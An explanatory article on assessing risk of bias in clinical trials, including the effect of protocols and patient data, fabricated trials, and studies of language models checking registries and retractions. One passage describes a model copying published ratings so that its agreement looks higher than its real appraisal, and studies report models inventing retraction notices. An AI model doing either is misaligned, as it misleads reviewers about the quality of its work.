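Reviewers can make some judgements from the published article, but for others they need the trial's protocol, its patient-level data, information from its authors or a decision by the review team. Extra information often changes human ratings. In one set of cancer trials, two reviewers changed their overall rating for 45% of the trials after seeing protocols and data, nearly always to a lower risk of bias. In other samples, extra information more often made trials look worse. A language model that receives only the article can't make these corrections.

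### Where the facts are

The table shows where a reviewer will usually find the deciding facts for each RoB 2 domain and each GRADE reason for lowering certainty.

| Judgement | Where to look | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *RoB 2:* randomisation process | Paper, then protocol or authors | Many papers do not say who held the allocation list |
| Deviations from interventions | Paper and the review's question | Papers usually describe blinding and analysis, but the team chooses which effect to estimate |
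| Missing outcome data | Paper for numbers, authors or patient-level data for reasons | Papers often count dropouts without explaining how they fared |
| Measurement of the outcome | Paper, sometimes the protocol | Papers usually name the measure and often who assessed it |
| Selection of the reported result | Registry record, protocol or analysis plan | The reviewer needs a plan that predates the results |
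| *GRADE:* risk of bias | Trial ratings and the review's question | The team decides when weak trials dominate |
| Inconsistency | Papers and the review's question | Papers give the estimates, but the team decides how much spread matters |
| Indirectness | Papers and the review's question | Papers describe the participants, but the team decides which patients it is asking about |
| Imprecision | Papers and the review's question | The team sets the smallest effect that matters |
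| Publication bias | Registries, regulators and drug companies | An unpublished trial has no paper |

The review team has to make some choices itself, however many documents it has. In the stroke example, a reviewer couldn't learn from any protocol or dataset whether 6 fewer strokes per 1,000 people is enough to matter.

Sometimes the document a reviewer needs doesn't exist. *The impact of using near-infrared autofluorescence on parathyroid gland parameters*, a review of nine trials in thyroid surgery, rates two of them as having "some concerns", mainly because they had no registered protocol. Reviewers therefore couldn't compare the results with what had been planned, so the rating partly reflects a missing document rather than a known fault.

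### Not reported or not done?

Trial staff may have concealed the allocation even if the paper does not mention it. *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) compared 58 papers with the protocols of the 56 trials they described. A US cancer research group had run all the trials, and its statistical office checked the data.

| Feature | Present in the trials | Reported in the papers |
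|---|---|---|
| Adequate allocation concealment | 100% | 41% |
| Sample size calculated in advance | 76% | 16% |
| Outcomes clearly defined in advance | 76% | 10% |
| Participants analysed in their assigned groups | 83% | 69% |
| Dropouts described | 91% | 91% |

A reviewer with only the papers would have found no description of allocation concealment in 59% of them, although central randomisation had concealed the allocation in every trial. Handoll (2004) replied in *Quality of randomised controlled trials* that an established and motivated group was likely to run its trials well, but that methods are not good in all fields.

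Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials does not reflect the actual*, found the same pattern in 429 trials from eight such groups. They also found that poor *reporting* of concealment was associated with a 6% difference in effect size, and poor reporting of blinding with a 24% difference, but they found no such link for the *actual* methods in the protocols. They call both differences exaggerations, but the two ratios (0.94 and 1.24) lie on opposite sides of 1, so their direction is hard to interpret. The result still suggests that researchers who estimate the effects of bias from published papers may partly be measuring the quality of reporting.

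Asking a trial's investigators can also reveal that the trial was less rigorous than its paper suggests. According to *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals*, only about 7% of the studies that called themselves randomised trials had truly randomised their participants. An earlier team contacted the investigators behind 77 such studies and found that two were truly randomised.

When a paper does not describe allocation concealment, a reviewer's conclusion should depend on how common concealment is among similar trials. Suppose that half of the papers on concealed trials describe the concealment, and that no paper reports concealment that did not happen. If 90 out of 100 trials were concealed, 55 papers would not describe concealment, and 45 of those (82%) would be about concealed trials. If only 30 were concealed, 85 papers would not describe it, and 15 of those (18%) would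 be about concealed trials. The RoB 2 guidance uses similar reasoning when it allows reviewers to answer "probably yes" for a large trial by an experienced unit.

Reporting has improved since these studies but is still incomplete. *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* (2026) covers 74 published articles. Only 65% explained how the trialists generated the random sequence, 64% described how staff carried out the allocation, and 31% said where to find the protocol.

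### How extra information changes ratings

The most detailed comparison is Vale, Tierney and Burdett (2013), *Can trial quality be reliably assessed from published reports of cancer trials*. Their group had already obtained patient-level data for 13 meta-analyses, along with protocols or forms that trialists had filled in. Two reviewers rated 95 trials with RoB 1, first using the publications alone and then with the extra material.

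| | Low risk, paper alone | Low risk, with extra information | Same rating both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 42 trials | 69 trials | 69% |
| Allocation concealment | 40 | 89 | 48% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 74 | 90 | 80% |
| Selective reporting | 37 | 90 | 42% |
| **Overall** | **23** | **64** | **55%** |

The published counts imply that all 49 changes on allocation concealment were from "unclear" to "low". At least 42 of the 43 changes in the overall rating were also improvements. If the researchers had rated trials from the papers alone and kept only the low-risk ones, five of their 13 meta-analyses would have had no trials left. Another would have kept only 2 of its 14 trials, with 338 of 3,995 patients.

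The changes on selective reporting need a different explanation. The reviewers rated 48 trials high risk for selective reporting when they used the papers alone, but only 5 when they had the extra information. This is probably partly because they now had the patients' data and could analyse outcomes the papers had left out. In that case the published results were still selective, but the review no longer depended on them. The same applies to participants whom the trialists had excluded from the analysis, if the reviewers could put them back.

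The sample also made good ratings more likely. All the trials were about cancer and the outcome was survival, which is hard to misjudge, so the reviewers rated every trial as having a low risk of bias on both blinding items. They also had their earlier ratings to start from, which may have made the second set more similar to the first.

The reviewers applied the same rules throughout, but their ratings from the papers alone matched their overall ratings, which drew on more information, only 55% of the time. If a reference standard uses protocols and patient data, a language model that sees only the article could read it perfectly and still agree with the standard only about that often. Missing information can't explain all the disagreement in the model studies, because few review teams have patient-level data and Bertizzolo's team found that most disagreements between human teams come from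 interpretation.

Extra information had a less favourable effect in *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014). The team first rated the risk of bias in 14 trials of oseltamivir, the flu drug sold as Tamiflu, using core reports, the main part of the clinical study reports that the manufacturer Roche wrote for regulators. It later rated the same trials using the full reports, whose appendices include protocols, analysis plans and randomisation lists.

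The team decided that a full report should include all the details, so it rated anything missing as a high risk of bias. After a peer reviewer's comment, it also reported the results with "unclear" as an option. The table gives counts for the 130 ratings, with "unclear" treated as halfway between "low" and "high".

| Change after reading the full report | Missing details count as "high" | "Unclear" allowed |
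|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 14 | 29 |
| No change | 54 | 66 |
| Higher risk | 62 | 35 |

Much of the move towards "high" therefore came from the rule on missing details. With "unclear" allowed, increases and decreases in rated risk were almost balanced, although 12 ratings still went from "low" to "high". The raters had also changed, from an external reviewer for the core reports to the team itself for the later ratings, which it settled in a group discussion.

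The full reports contained facts that no journal article would give. Only one of the 14 trials had a protocol dated before the first participant enrolled, and no report clearly stated when the trialists had unblinded the data. In another trial, the placebo capsules had light yellow caps and the drug capsules had ivory ones, while the shorter descriptions mentioned only a "matching placebo". Rating the trials still took judgement even with the extra material, and Jefferson and colleagues describe long debates before they agreed on a rating.

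### One trial, rated three times

Ratings for one trial can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. A paper reports that a new drug reduced back pain at 12 weeks in a trial of 240 people. A computer generated the random list, and the groups were similar at the start, but the paper doesn't mention who kept the list. It gives results for one pain questionnaire and doesn't refer to a protocol. A reviewer using RoB 2 has no information on concealment or the planned analysis, and so gives "some concerns" for both the randomisation process and the selection of the reported result. Suppose the other three domains are rated as low risk of bias.

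The reviewer emails the lead author, who replies that a pharmacist at another hospital held the list and gave out each assignment by telephone after the participant had enrolled. The assignments were therefore properly concealed, so the reviewer changes the rating for the randomisation domain to "low" risk of bias.

The reviewer then opens the registry record, which predates the trial. The record lists a different pain questionnaire as the main outcome and the published one as secondary. Either questionnaire would have been eligible for the review. The paper reports only the one that showed a benefit, so the trialists probably selected that result, and the reviewer rates the last domain as high risk.

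| | Paper alone | With the author's reply | With the reply and the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Some concerns | Low | Low |
| Selection of the reported result | Some concerns | Some concerns | High |
| **Overall** | **Some concerns** | **Some concerns** | **High** |

The rating based on the paper alone correctly reflected what the reviewer could find there, but a study that scored a model against the last column would mark that rating wrong on both domains. The reviewer could also ask the author for the results of the planned questionnaire. If the author sent them, the team could use those results instead, and the selection problem would largely disappear.

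### Is it worth asking?

Looking for more information takes time. Jefferson and colleagues needed the equivalent of one full-time researcher for six months to reconstruct the oseltamivir trial programmes, and for about three years Roche had refused their requests for full reports. Few teams could do this for every trial. Vale and colleagues suggest that a team with limited resources should concentrate on the trials with the least information.

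Asking authors for missing details can also introduce bias, because those whose trials used sound methods may be more willing to reply. Suppose 40 papers don't describe allocation concealment, but 30 of the trials did conceal allocation. If authors reply for 60% of the concealed trials and only 20% of the others, the review team hears about 18 of the 30 and 2 of the 10. Among the replies, 90% of trials concealed allocation, compared with 75% of all 40. If the team then keeps only low-risk trials, it loses 12 concealed trials because their authors did not reply. Authors may also misremember what happened, or describe what they had planned.

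But relying on papers alone similarly biases judgements towards trials with thorough write-ups. In Vale's sample, the reviewers rated 83% of trials published by 1996 "unclear" overall from the paper, compared with 61% of later ones. CONSORT, a guideline on what trial reports should contain, was published in 1996. A team that never contacts authors will therefore tend to favour newer trials, whether or not they were better.

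The objection is thus a good reason to seek information consistently, but not to avoid seeking it. Registry records and published protocols come first because a team can check them for every trial without needing a reply. It can then send all authors the same open questions, such as "How did staff assign participants?", which are harder to answer with a convenient "yes". If it publishes the ratings with and without the replies, readers can see how much the conclusions depend on who answered.

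### Trials and results that never appeared

Sometimes a whole trial, or its result for one outcome, is missing from a meta-analysis because the finding was unwelcome. Reviewers can assess this with ROB-ME, a tool for risk of bias due to missing evidence, which has four steps:

1. List the meta-analyses to assess, and the study designs and results that were eligible for each.
2. For every eligible study, note whether its result is missing and whether the reason probably has to do with the result itself.
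3. Consider whether there may be further studies that nobody has found.
4. Answer eight signalling questions, which lead to a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

A reviewer can't complete these steps from the included papers. The second step requires protocols or registry records for studies that may have reported nothing on the outcome. The third requires guessing how often studies in the field go unpublished. The unpublished share can be large. In an influential pooled analysis of oseltamivir, 8 of the 10 trials had never been published separately.

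In *Variation observed in consensus judgments between pairs of reviewers*, Kanukula and colleagues measured agreement on ROB-ME among four pairs of assessors. Two pairs assessed each of the 42 nutrition meta-analyses. The assessors received the study reports, partly completed forms, a detailed manual and instructional videos, and each pair reached a consensus on its answers.

The two pairs gave the same rating for 18 of the 42 meta-analyses (43%) and opposite ratings for only 3. The published agreement coefficient, which gives two-thirds credit for ratings one step apart, is 0.47, with a wide confidence interval (0.14 to 0.80). Fleiss' kappa, which gives no such credit, is 0.02 when calculated from the published counts, meaning the pairs matched exactly hardly more often than chance would predict.

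Agreement was lowest on a question about the funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing, one side of the graph may look empty. Some pairs read such a pattern as evidence of missing studies, while others thought there were too few points to tell. In 40% of the meta-analyses, the plot had five points or fewer.

All the pairs had the same documents, so better access to information would not have removed these disagreements. Only two of the eight assessors had done research on nutrition, and Kanukula and colleagues think people who know the field and its studies might agree more often.

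### When the trial itself is false

Risk-of-bias tools rely on the trial report being honest. A reviewer checks whether the report describes a random allocation sequence, concealed allocation and few dropouts. Someone who invents patients can also invent these details, so a fabricated trial can get a low risk-of-bias rating in every domain. Cochrane (2026) states that the tools were not designed to find such problems and fail to find them.

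Patient-level data give a reviewer much more to check. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle, an editor at the journal, examined 526 trials submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. For 153 of them, Carlisle had a spreadsheet of each participant's values. Carlisle counted copied figures, repeated blocks of rows, impossible values and wrong calculations as "false" data, and called a trial a "zombie" if the problems seemed bad enough to justify a retraction.

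| | With patient-level data | Without patient-level data |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| "Zombie" trials | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The comparison is not quite fair, because until early 2019 the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. After that, it routinely asked for them from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most trials. Comparing the two periods gives a rough check on how much this selection matters. Carlisle found false data in 8 of the 16 early spreadsheets, and subtracting these from his totals leaves false data in about 43% of the 137 later ones. Selecting suspicious trials therefore doesn't explain most of the difference.

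The 44% comes from submissions to one journal, including papers it later rejected, so it is still not an estimate for medicine as a whole. The share varied from 18% for Japan to 90% for Egypt. One person judged every trial, knowing where it came from, and acknowledges that this knowledge may have influenced the judgements. Some of the false data were honest errors, and the journal published two of these trials after their authors had corrected the data.

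A paper's summary figures were a poor guide to whether its trial data were false. Carlisle also tested whether the groups' average age, weight and other starting values were plausible for a random allocation, and 84% of the trials with false data passed at a common threshold for suspicion (p below 0.01). False data can be hard to spot even in a spreadsheet. In one trial that Carlisle had edited through five revisions before publication, copied blocks of data became visible only after the rows were sorted by age, height and weight.

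*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) found that the problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise looked like other trials. Identifying them often required patient-level data. Reviewers rarely have these data, which are frequently unavailable after publication.

INSPECT-SR is a tool for checking whether a trial is trustworthy with the information reviewers normally have. As the article *INSPECT-SR* describes, it has up to 21 checks in four domains:

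- **Notices after publication**, such as retractions (3 checks).
- **Conduct, governance and transparency** (5 checks).
- **Text and figures** (2 checks).
- **Results** (11 checks).

A "yes" to any check indicates a possible problem. The reviewer then judges each domain, and the trial overall, as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns". Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* adds that reviewers do not have to prove or assume misconduct, because an honest mistake can make data just as unreliable.

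Review teams use such checks in different ways. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis evaluating the effect of exercise*, a 2026 review on cancer-related swelling, one author applied INSPECT-SR, but the team did not use the ratings to decide which trials to include. For *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction*, the reviewers asked trialists for patient-level data and applied a different trustworthiness checklist to trials whose data they did not receive. They set a pass mark for the checklist that they called arbitrary. This approach is reasonable when only some trialists share their data, but the remaining trials still get a weaker check.

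### What a retraction changes

A fabricated trial can change a review's conclusion. In the hypothetical example below, a team combines three genuine trials with a fabricated one, weighting each by its precision.

| Evidence | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three genuine trials together | 0.95 | 0.81 to 1.11 |
| Fabricated trial | 0.55 | 0.43 to 0.69 |
| All four trials | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.92 |

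The treatment seems to reduce the risk by 20% when the fabricated trial is included, but has no clear effect when it is left out. A careful team would notice that one trial differs from the rest and might lower the certainty for inconsistency. But appraisal can also give the fabricated trial more influence. Suppose the genuine trials are at high risk of bias because they were unblinded, while the fabricated one is described as having perfect methods. Under Core GRADE, a team that considered one low-risk trial substantial enough would drop the genuine trials and rely entirely on the invented data.

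When a journal retracts a trial, the reviews that include it do not change until somebody removes the trial, repeats the meta-analysis and grades the evidence again. Guidelines may need revision too. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* reports that the World Health Organization used one research group's papers in its advice on oxygen during surgery, and revised the advice after the papers were retracted. Reviews can also be retracted. In *Can we trust the data?*, Carlisle (2024) recounts that Cochrane retracted Carlisle's own review of 737 trials of drugs against nausea after surgery.

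Retractions often come years after publication, if they come at all. *Anaesthesia* had issued a statement of concern about one zombie trial it had published, but was still waiting for the trialists' institution to finish an investigation that the journal had requested more than a year earlier. Of the submitted trials in which Carlisle found false data, 24 later appeared in print, mostly in other journals, and 15 of the 24 were zombies. A reviewer who looked only for retraction notices could have included these trials.

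## Can language models find and use information from outside the paper?

Language models can compare two versions of a trial's registry record fairly accurately, but there is little evidence that outside information brings their overall risk-of-bias ratings closer to people's. In one test from early 2025, four models failed to fetch public protocols, and overall agreement remained low even when human ratings filled that gap. Models also often miss that a journal has retracted a paper.

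For the RoB 2 domain on selection of the reported result, using a registry record takes five steps:

1. Identify the trial's registration.
2. Retrieve the version that was in force before the trial started.
3. Match the planned outcomes with the reported ones.
4. Decide whether a difference could have biased the result.
5. Revise the rating.

The studies below test one or two of these steps at a time, and none follows a model through all five.

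### Finding the protocol

Nyrhi and colleagues uploaded each article to their four models, together with its protocol if they had one. For trials without an uploaded protocol, the models correctly identified the registration numbers but did not retrieve the public protocols, even when prompted to. The researchers used the ordinary web chat without turning on any additional features, so the models may not have had a working search tool, and the result is weak evidence about models that can search the web.

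In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, the o3 model could search, and the human panel looked up registry entries whenever they were available. For selection of the reported result, o3 agreed more with the panel (κ 0.37, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.60) than with the original review authors (κ 0.15, −0.06 to 0.34). The intervals overlap, so this difference is only weak evidence that o3 had read the registries too. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that it had not, because their prompt told the model to use only reported information, which probably discouraged it from searching. They did not record how often it retrieved a protocol.

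In the published ratings for this domain, o3 flagged at least some concerns in 24 of the 50 trials and the panel did so in 18. Thirteen trials were flagged by both. A registry record might have settled the concern in some of the 11 trials that only o3 flagged, and might have revealed a problem in the five that only the panel flagged. Gandhi and colleagues propose testing a prompt that explicitly tells the model to find and read registry data.

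### How much do missing protocols explain?

Nyrhi's team checked whether missing protocols explained why the models agreed poorly with people on RoB 2. For trials with no available protocol, they used the human rating for selection of the reported result and recalculated the overall rating.

| | o3 | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|
| κ for selection of the reported result, after insertion | 0.95 | 0.96 |
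| Overall κ, before | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Overall κ, after | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The figure in the first row is high partly because the inserted ratings come from the reference standard and so always match it. The 0.95 shows that nearly all the disagreement on this domain was in trials where the researchers had replaced the model's rating, but it doesn't show that o3 would have rated the domain correctly if it had been given the protocol.

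The overall κ is more informative. It barely changed for o3, and the rise for DeepSeek v3 is well within the margin of error. An overall RoB 2 rating can be no better than that of its worst domain, so resolving a concern in one domain doesn't change the overall rating if the model rated another domain just as badly. Nyrhi and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to models being too strict.

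Gandhi's published ratings allow the same check. Replacing o3's ratings for this domain with the panel's changes only 2 of the 50 overall ratings. Both then match the panel, raising the number of matches from 23 to 25. The overall ratings of the other nine trials that only o3 had flagged on this domain don't change, because o3 had rated another domain at least as badly.

The effect of missing protocols on this one domain therefore explains little of o3's disagreement. Their effect on the other domains, which neither calculation covers, may explain more. For example, a protocol can show how staff concealed the allocation, and extra information often changed the rating for allocation concealment in Vale's cancer trials.

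### Which version of the record?

Trialists can edit a registry record while a trial is running and after it ends. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* describes a rule for human reviewers: if the trialists changed the record after the trial's start date, use the last version from before that date. A model that opens only the current version can miss a switched outcome, as an extension of the back-pain example shows.

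| Date | Event | Main outcome in the record |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Trialists register the trial | Questionnaire A |
| April 2021 | First participant enrols | Questionnaire A |
| June 2022 | Last follow-up visit | Questionnaire A |
| September 2022 | Trialists edit the record | Questionnaire B |
| January 2023 | Paper reports questionnaire B | Questionnaire B |

In January 2023, the current record matches the paper exactly. A model that compares the two would find no problem and might lower the risk rating from "some concerns" to "low", even though the March 2021 version of the record would support "high". Retrieving the record would then make the rating less accurate than using the paper alone.

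Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) report in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* that protocols and analysis plans are rarely public before a trial begins, and that trialists upload most of them with the results. A model that finds one still has to work out which parts predate the data.

### Matching outcomes and detecting changes

Ying's team tested how well language models compare versions of a trial's record on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest trial registry. They developed prompts on 225 trials and tested them on 150 others. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each compared the last version from before the trial started with the latest version, which included the posted results. The final answer was the one that at least two models gave.

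| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Pair up outcomes that are in both versions | 821 of 829 (99.0%) |
| Find planned outcomes missing from the latest version | 195 of 203 (96.1%) |
| Find outcomes added after the start | 422 of 431 (97.9%) |

Sensitivity for detecting whether a paired outcome had changed was 0.97, and positive predictive value was 0.95. The positive predictive value is less impressive than it looks because 689 of the 821 correctly paired outcomes had changed, so flagging all 821 would have given a value of 0.84. The two human raters also read one model's answers and explanations while they judged the records. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have deferred to the model, which would make it look more accurate.

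GPT-4o took 96 seconds per trial, but people needed about 27 minutes to check its output, close to the 28 minutes Minozzi's raters took for a whole RoB 2 assessment. A reviewer interested in only one outcome would have much less to check.

In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used GPT-4o on a far larger set of 27,227 trials of drugs regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. GPT-4o classified 40.7% of the trials as having added, removed or substantially modified a primary outcome after the trial started. The researchers measured its accuracy on 100 records that people had labelled.

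| Change to a primary outcome | Share of trials | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14.1% | 0.88 |
| Removal | 11.5% | 0.81 |
| Substantial modification | 33.4% | 0.67 |

The model is worst at detecting the most common type of change. If sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 0.67, a third of the modifications it reported would be false and it would miss a third of the real ones. These false reports and misses would roughly cancel out in a total, so 40.7% may still be a fair estimate for the field, but either error could mislead a reviewer checking one particular trial.

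Ying's method did better, perhaps because it used three models, long worked examples and separate prompts for each element of an outcome. Accuracy fell when the team left out the full examples. But Ying's team also counted smaller changes and included secondary outcomes, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Both teams compared registry entries only with other registry entries, but a systematic reviewer usually has to compare the registry with a journal article. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* reports that manual comparison found an inconsistency in at least one primary outcome in 33.4% of trials, and that trials with a changed primary outcome reported larger effects. Ying and colleagues expect this comparison to be harder to automate, because an article may define an outcome partly in the methods and partly in a table or figure.

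*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether language models can tell, without additional training, if a trial's primary outcome and a reported outcome are similar or different. To be useful in a review, a model would also have to find both outcomes in the documents.

### Deciding whether a change matters

Many edits to a registry record are harmless. The most common edit in Ying's sample added the variable type, meaning whether the trialists would analyse the outcome as a number or as categories. This makes the definition more complete without necessarily contradicting the plan. Edits to the time point more often actually changed the definition.

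Vague plans are a bigger obstacle. Human raters found that only 12.8% of outcomes in the early registrations had a complete definition. If a registration lists only "pain at 12 weeks", trialists can report whichever of two questionnaires gave the better result and still match the registration. A model that reports "no deviation" is correct about the text, even though the trialists may have selected the result.

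The timing of a change also matters, because RoB 2 is concerned with choices that trialists made after seeing the data. A change made halfway through recruitment, before anyone has seen results, may be an improvement. Ying's method does not account for timing, and the researchers say it cannot determine whether a change is important or scientifically justified.

*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that leaves this decision to a person. The user enters a ClinicalTrials.gov number and uploads the paper. The software fetches the record, splits both documents into short passages and retrieves those most relevant to each item, such as the primary outcome or the sample size. A language model then answers "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence", with links to the exact passages. It judges each item separately, so a mistake on one does not influence the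 next.

The developers illustrate the tool with an invented diabetes trial that has three deviations:

- The registered primary outcome was the change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of participants below 7%.
- The trialists excluded people with a kidney function below 45, while the record says 30.
- The trial enrolled 212 people instead of 300 and stopped early.

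All three differences are real, but only the first is direct evidence that the trialists may have selected the reported result. The second mainly affects which patients the result applies to. The third is a shortfall in recruitment, and the guidance for *INSPECT-SR*, the trustworthiness tool, cautions against penalising trials for that. A model that lowered its rating for every deviation would make the same mistake as the overly strict models in Nyrhi's study.

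Cummins and colleagues have not yet published accuracy figures for RegCheck. They report that in informal testing it caught deviations that members of their team had missed, but they warn that it can also raise false alarms and miss real changes. The next version of INSPECT-SR will still include it as an endorsed tool. The endorsement is reasonable for a tool that points reviewers to passages, since few people check registries at all. In a survey that Cummins and colleagues cite, only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry information in the past two years. The informal testing would not be enough evidence to let RegCheck change ratings unsupervised.

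### The wrong trial and the copied rating

A model that searches for a trial's registry record can retrieve the wrong one. One research group may run two trials of the same drug in similar patients, or follow a trial with an extension study under a new registration number. If the model compares the paper with the wrong record, the outcomes may differ simply because the trials are different, and the model may report outcome switching that never happened. A reviewer can catch most such errors by checking that the dates, sponsor, treatment groups and planned enrolment match. RegCheck avoids some of them because the user supplies the registration number.

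The model may also find a published systematic review that has already rated the trial. If it copies that rating, its agreement with the review rises even though it hasn't appraised the trial. The effect could be large. In Gumus's experiment on GRADE, models scored far higher when they could find the Cochrane review that contained the answer.

Copying published ratings makes a model look better than it is in a validation study, and in an actual review it means that the supposed second opinion repeats the first, including any mistakes. In Gandhi's study, o3 agreed too little with the original authors to have copied much, but a model that searches more readily might. Researchers can guard against this by blocking published reviews and logging every page the model opens. Reviewers can require a dated quotation from the protocol or registry for each changed answer, and reject another team's rating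 as evidence.

### Do models notice retractions?

Checking for a retraction should be easier than comparing outcomes, because the answer is usually public and needs no judgement. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models had no internet access, but their training data ended at least nine months after the last retraction.

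| Model | Retracted articles recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

All three models missed the same 125 retracted articles, and a majority vote would have found only 23, fewer than GPT OSS found alone. The models often justified their answers by noting that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. Three articles in a comparison set had titles that began with the word "RETRACTED", and the models given the full text recognised this in eight of nine answers.

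False alarms were rare, at 55 in about 49,000 usable answers. But when a model declared an article retracted, it usually gave wrong reasons, and some answers included a detailed but invented retraction notice.

Those models answered a direct question, whereas an appraiser's prompt normally asks about quality and does not mention retraction. An earlier study by Thelwall's group tested this situation with GPT-4o mini and 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other validity concerns. According to Library Learning Space's *Study finds the chatbot doesn’t acknowledge concerns with problematic studies* (2025), the model was asked to evaluate each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and Horizons reports that 190 of the papers received ratings at or near the top of the scale.

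Internet access does not fully solve the problem. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025, asking each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools marketed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. Depending on the tool, 2 to 8 of the 15 articles appeared without a warning in overviews of their topic. The test was strict, since a tool that called an article "controversial" but not retracted got no credit.

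Asking a chatbot to screen a reference list for retractions is no safer. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots, given 132 references, missed or misidentified retracted papers and gave different answers to the same prompt. A review team can instead use ordinary software to look up each article in the Retraction Watch database, from which Labenbacher and colleagues took their test articles. The team can then give the model the result instead of relying on its recall.

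### Automated checks for suspect data

A lookup finds only the trials that a journal has already retracted. For the rest, a general request to look for errors does little to help a reviewer choose which trials to investigate, at least with the models Thelwall tested. When asked whether articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, the models answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and journal. In the journal *Healthcare*, the share was between 86% and 99%. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found only two in which the claimed error was plausible and more than minor.

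Narrower checks work better, and some need no language model. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes forensic methods such as the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is mathematically possible. If 20 people give whole-number pain scores, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 4.32 is impossible. A language model could find the average and the number of participants in the article, and ordinary software could do the arithmetic.

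Such tests catch careless fabrication and typing errors, but someone who invents a complete spreadsheet and calculates the averages from it will automatically pass the GRIM test. According to the same article, fabricated patient data can be statistically plausible and largely escape automated detection.

INSPECT-AI, a tool from the University of Aberdeen, uses a language model to help people work through the INSPECT-SR checks and records how they reached each judgement. *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (2026) presents a first collection of 140 expert assessments made with the tool, covering 95 trial publications. Researchers could use the collection to trace where two experts diverged on the same trial. To find out whether the tool helps people detect more untrustworthy trials, researchers would need to compare its users with experts working without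 it, preferably on trials whose patient-level data someone has already examined.

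## Does agreement with human reviewers show that an appraisal is right?

A model and a reviewer can agree on a rating and both be wrong. A model that repeats reviewers' mistakes may even score higher for agreement than one that avoids them. Researchers have therefore also compared ratings with trial results and later evidence. On average, trials with poor ratings for randomisation report larger benefits, and later evidence usually supports estimates rated as high certainty. These findings support the ratings as a group, but they can't show whether any single rating is correct.

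### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if different appraisers, or the same appraiser on different days, give the same trial the same rating. They are valid if they reflect how likely it is that bias distorted the trial's result. Armijo-Olivo's panel, for example, chose "unclear" whenever an article did not fully describe a trial's envelopes. People who follow this rule will agree with each other, but if most of those envelopes were sound, their ratings will be reliable and still have little to do with bias.

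Hartling, Hamm and Milne (2012) point out in *Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments* that, in measurement theory, a test cannot be valid without being reliable. If raters give the same trial different ratings, some of them must be wrong. But partly reliable ratings can still be partly valid, so a pattern across thousands of them may be real even though a single rating is weak evidence about its trial.

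### An example with known answers

Suppose that every trial is either biased or not, and that somebody knows which. Two people each give the right answer for 80% of trials, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68% of trials. For any two raters with accuracies a and b, the formula is:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

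| Rater | Right | Agrees with one of the people |
|---|---|---|
| The other person | 80% | 68% |
| A better model | 90% | 74% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 80% |
| A model that repeats this person's answer for 95% of trials | 77% | 95% |

The perfect model disagrees with the person only on the 20% of trials that the person gets wrong. The model in the last row repeats the person's answer 95% of the time, whether or not that answer is right, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. It has the highest agreement in the table but is the least accurate rater. A real model could come close to this by recalling published ratings or by learning one team's habits in training.

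Disagreement between two reviewers limits how accurate they can be. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 32% of trials, their error rates add up to at least 32%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 84%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two reviewers can agree on every trial and be wrong about all of them.

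### When raters share their mistakes

Errors are rarely independent, because a vague sentence that misleads one reader may well mislead another. Suppose two people both misjudge the same 10 trials out of 100, and each also misjudges 10 that the other gets right. Each is still right on 80 trials, but they agree on 80 instead of the 68 expected if their errors were independent. Anyone who assumed independence would conclude from the 80 agreements that each person is right about 89% of the time.

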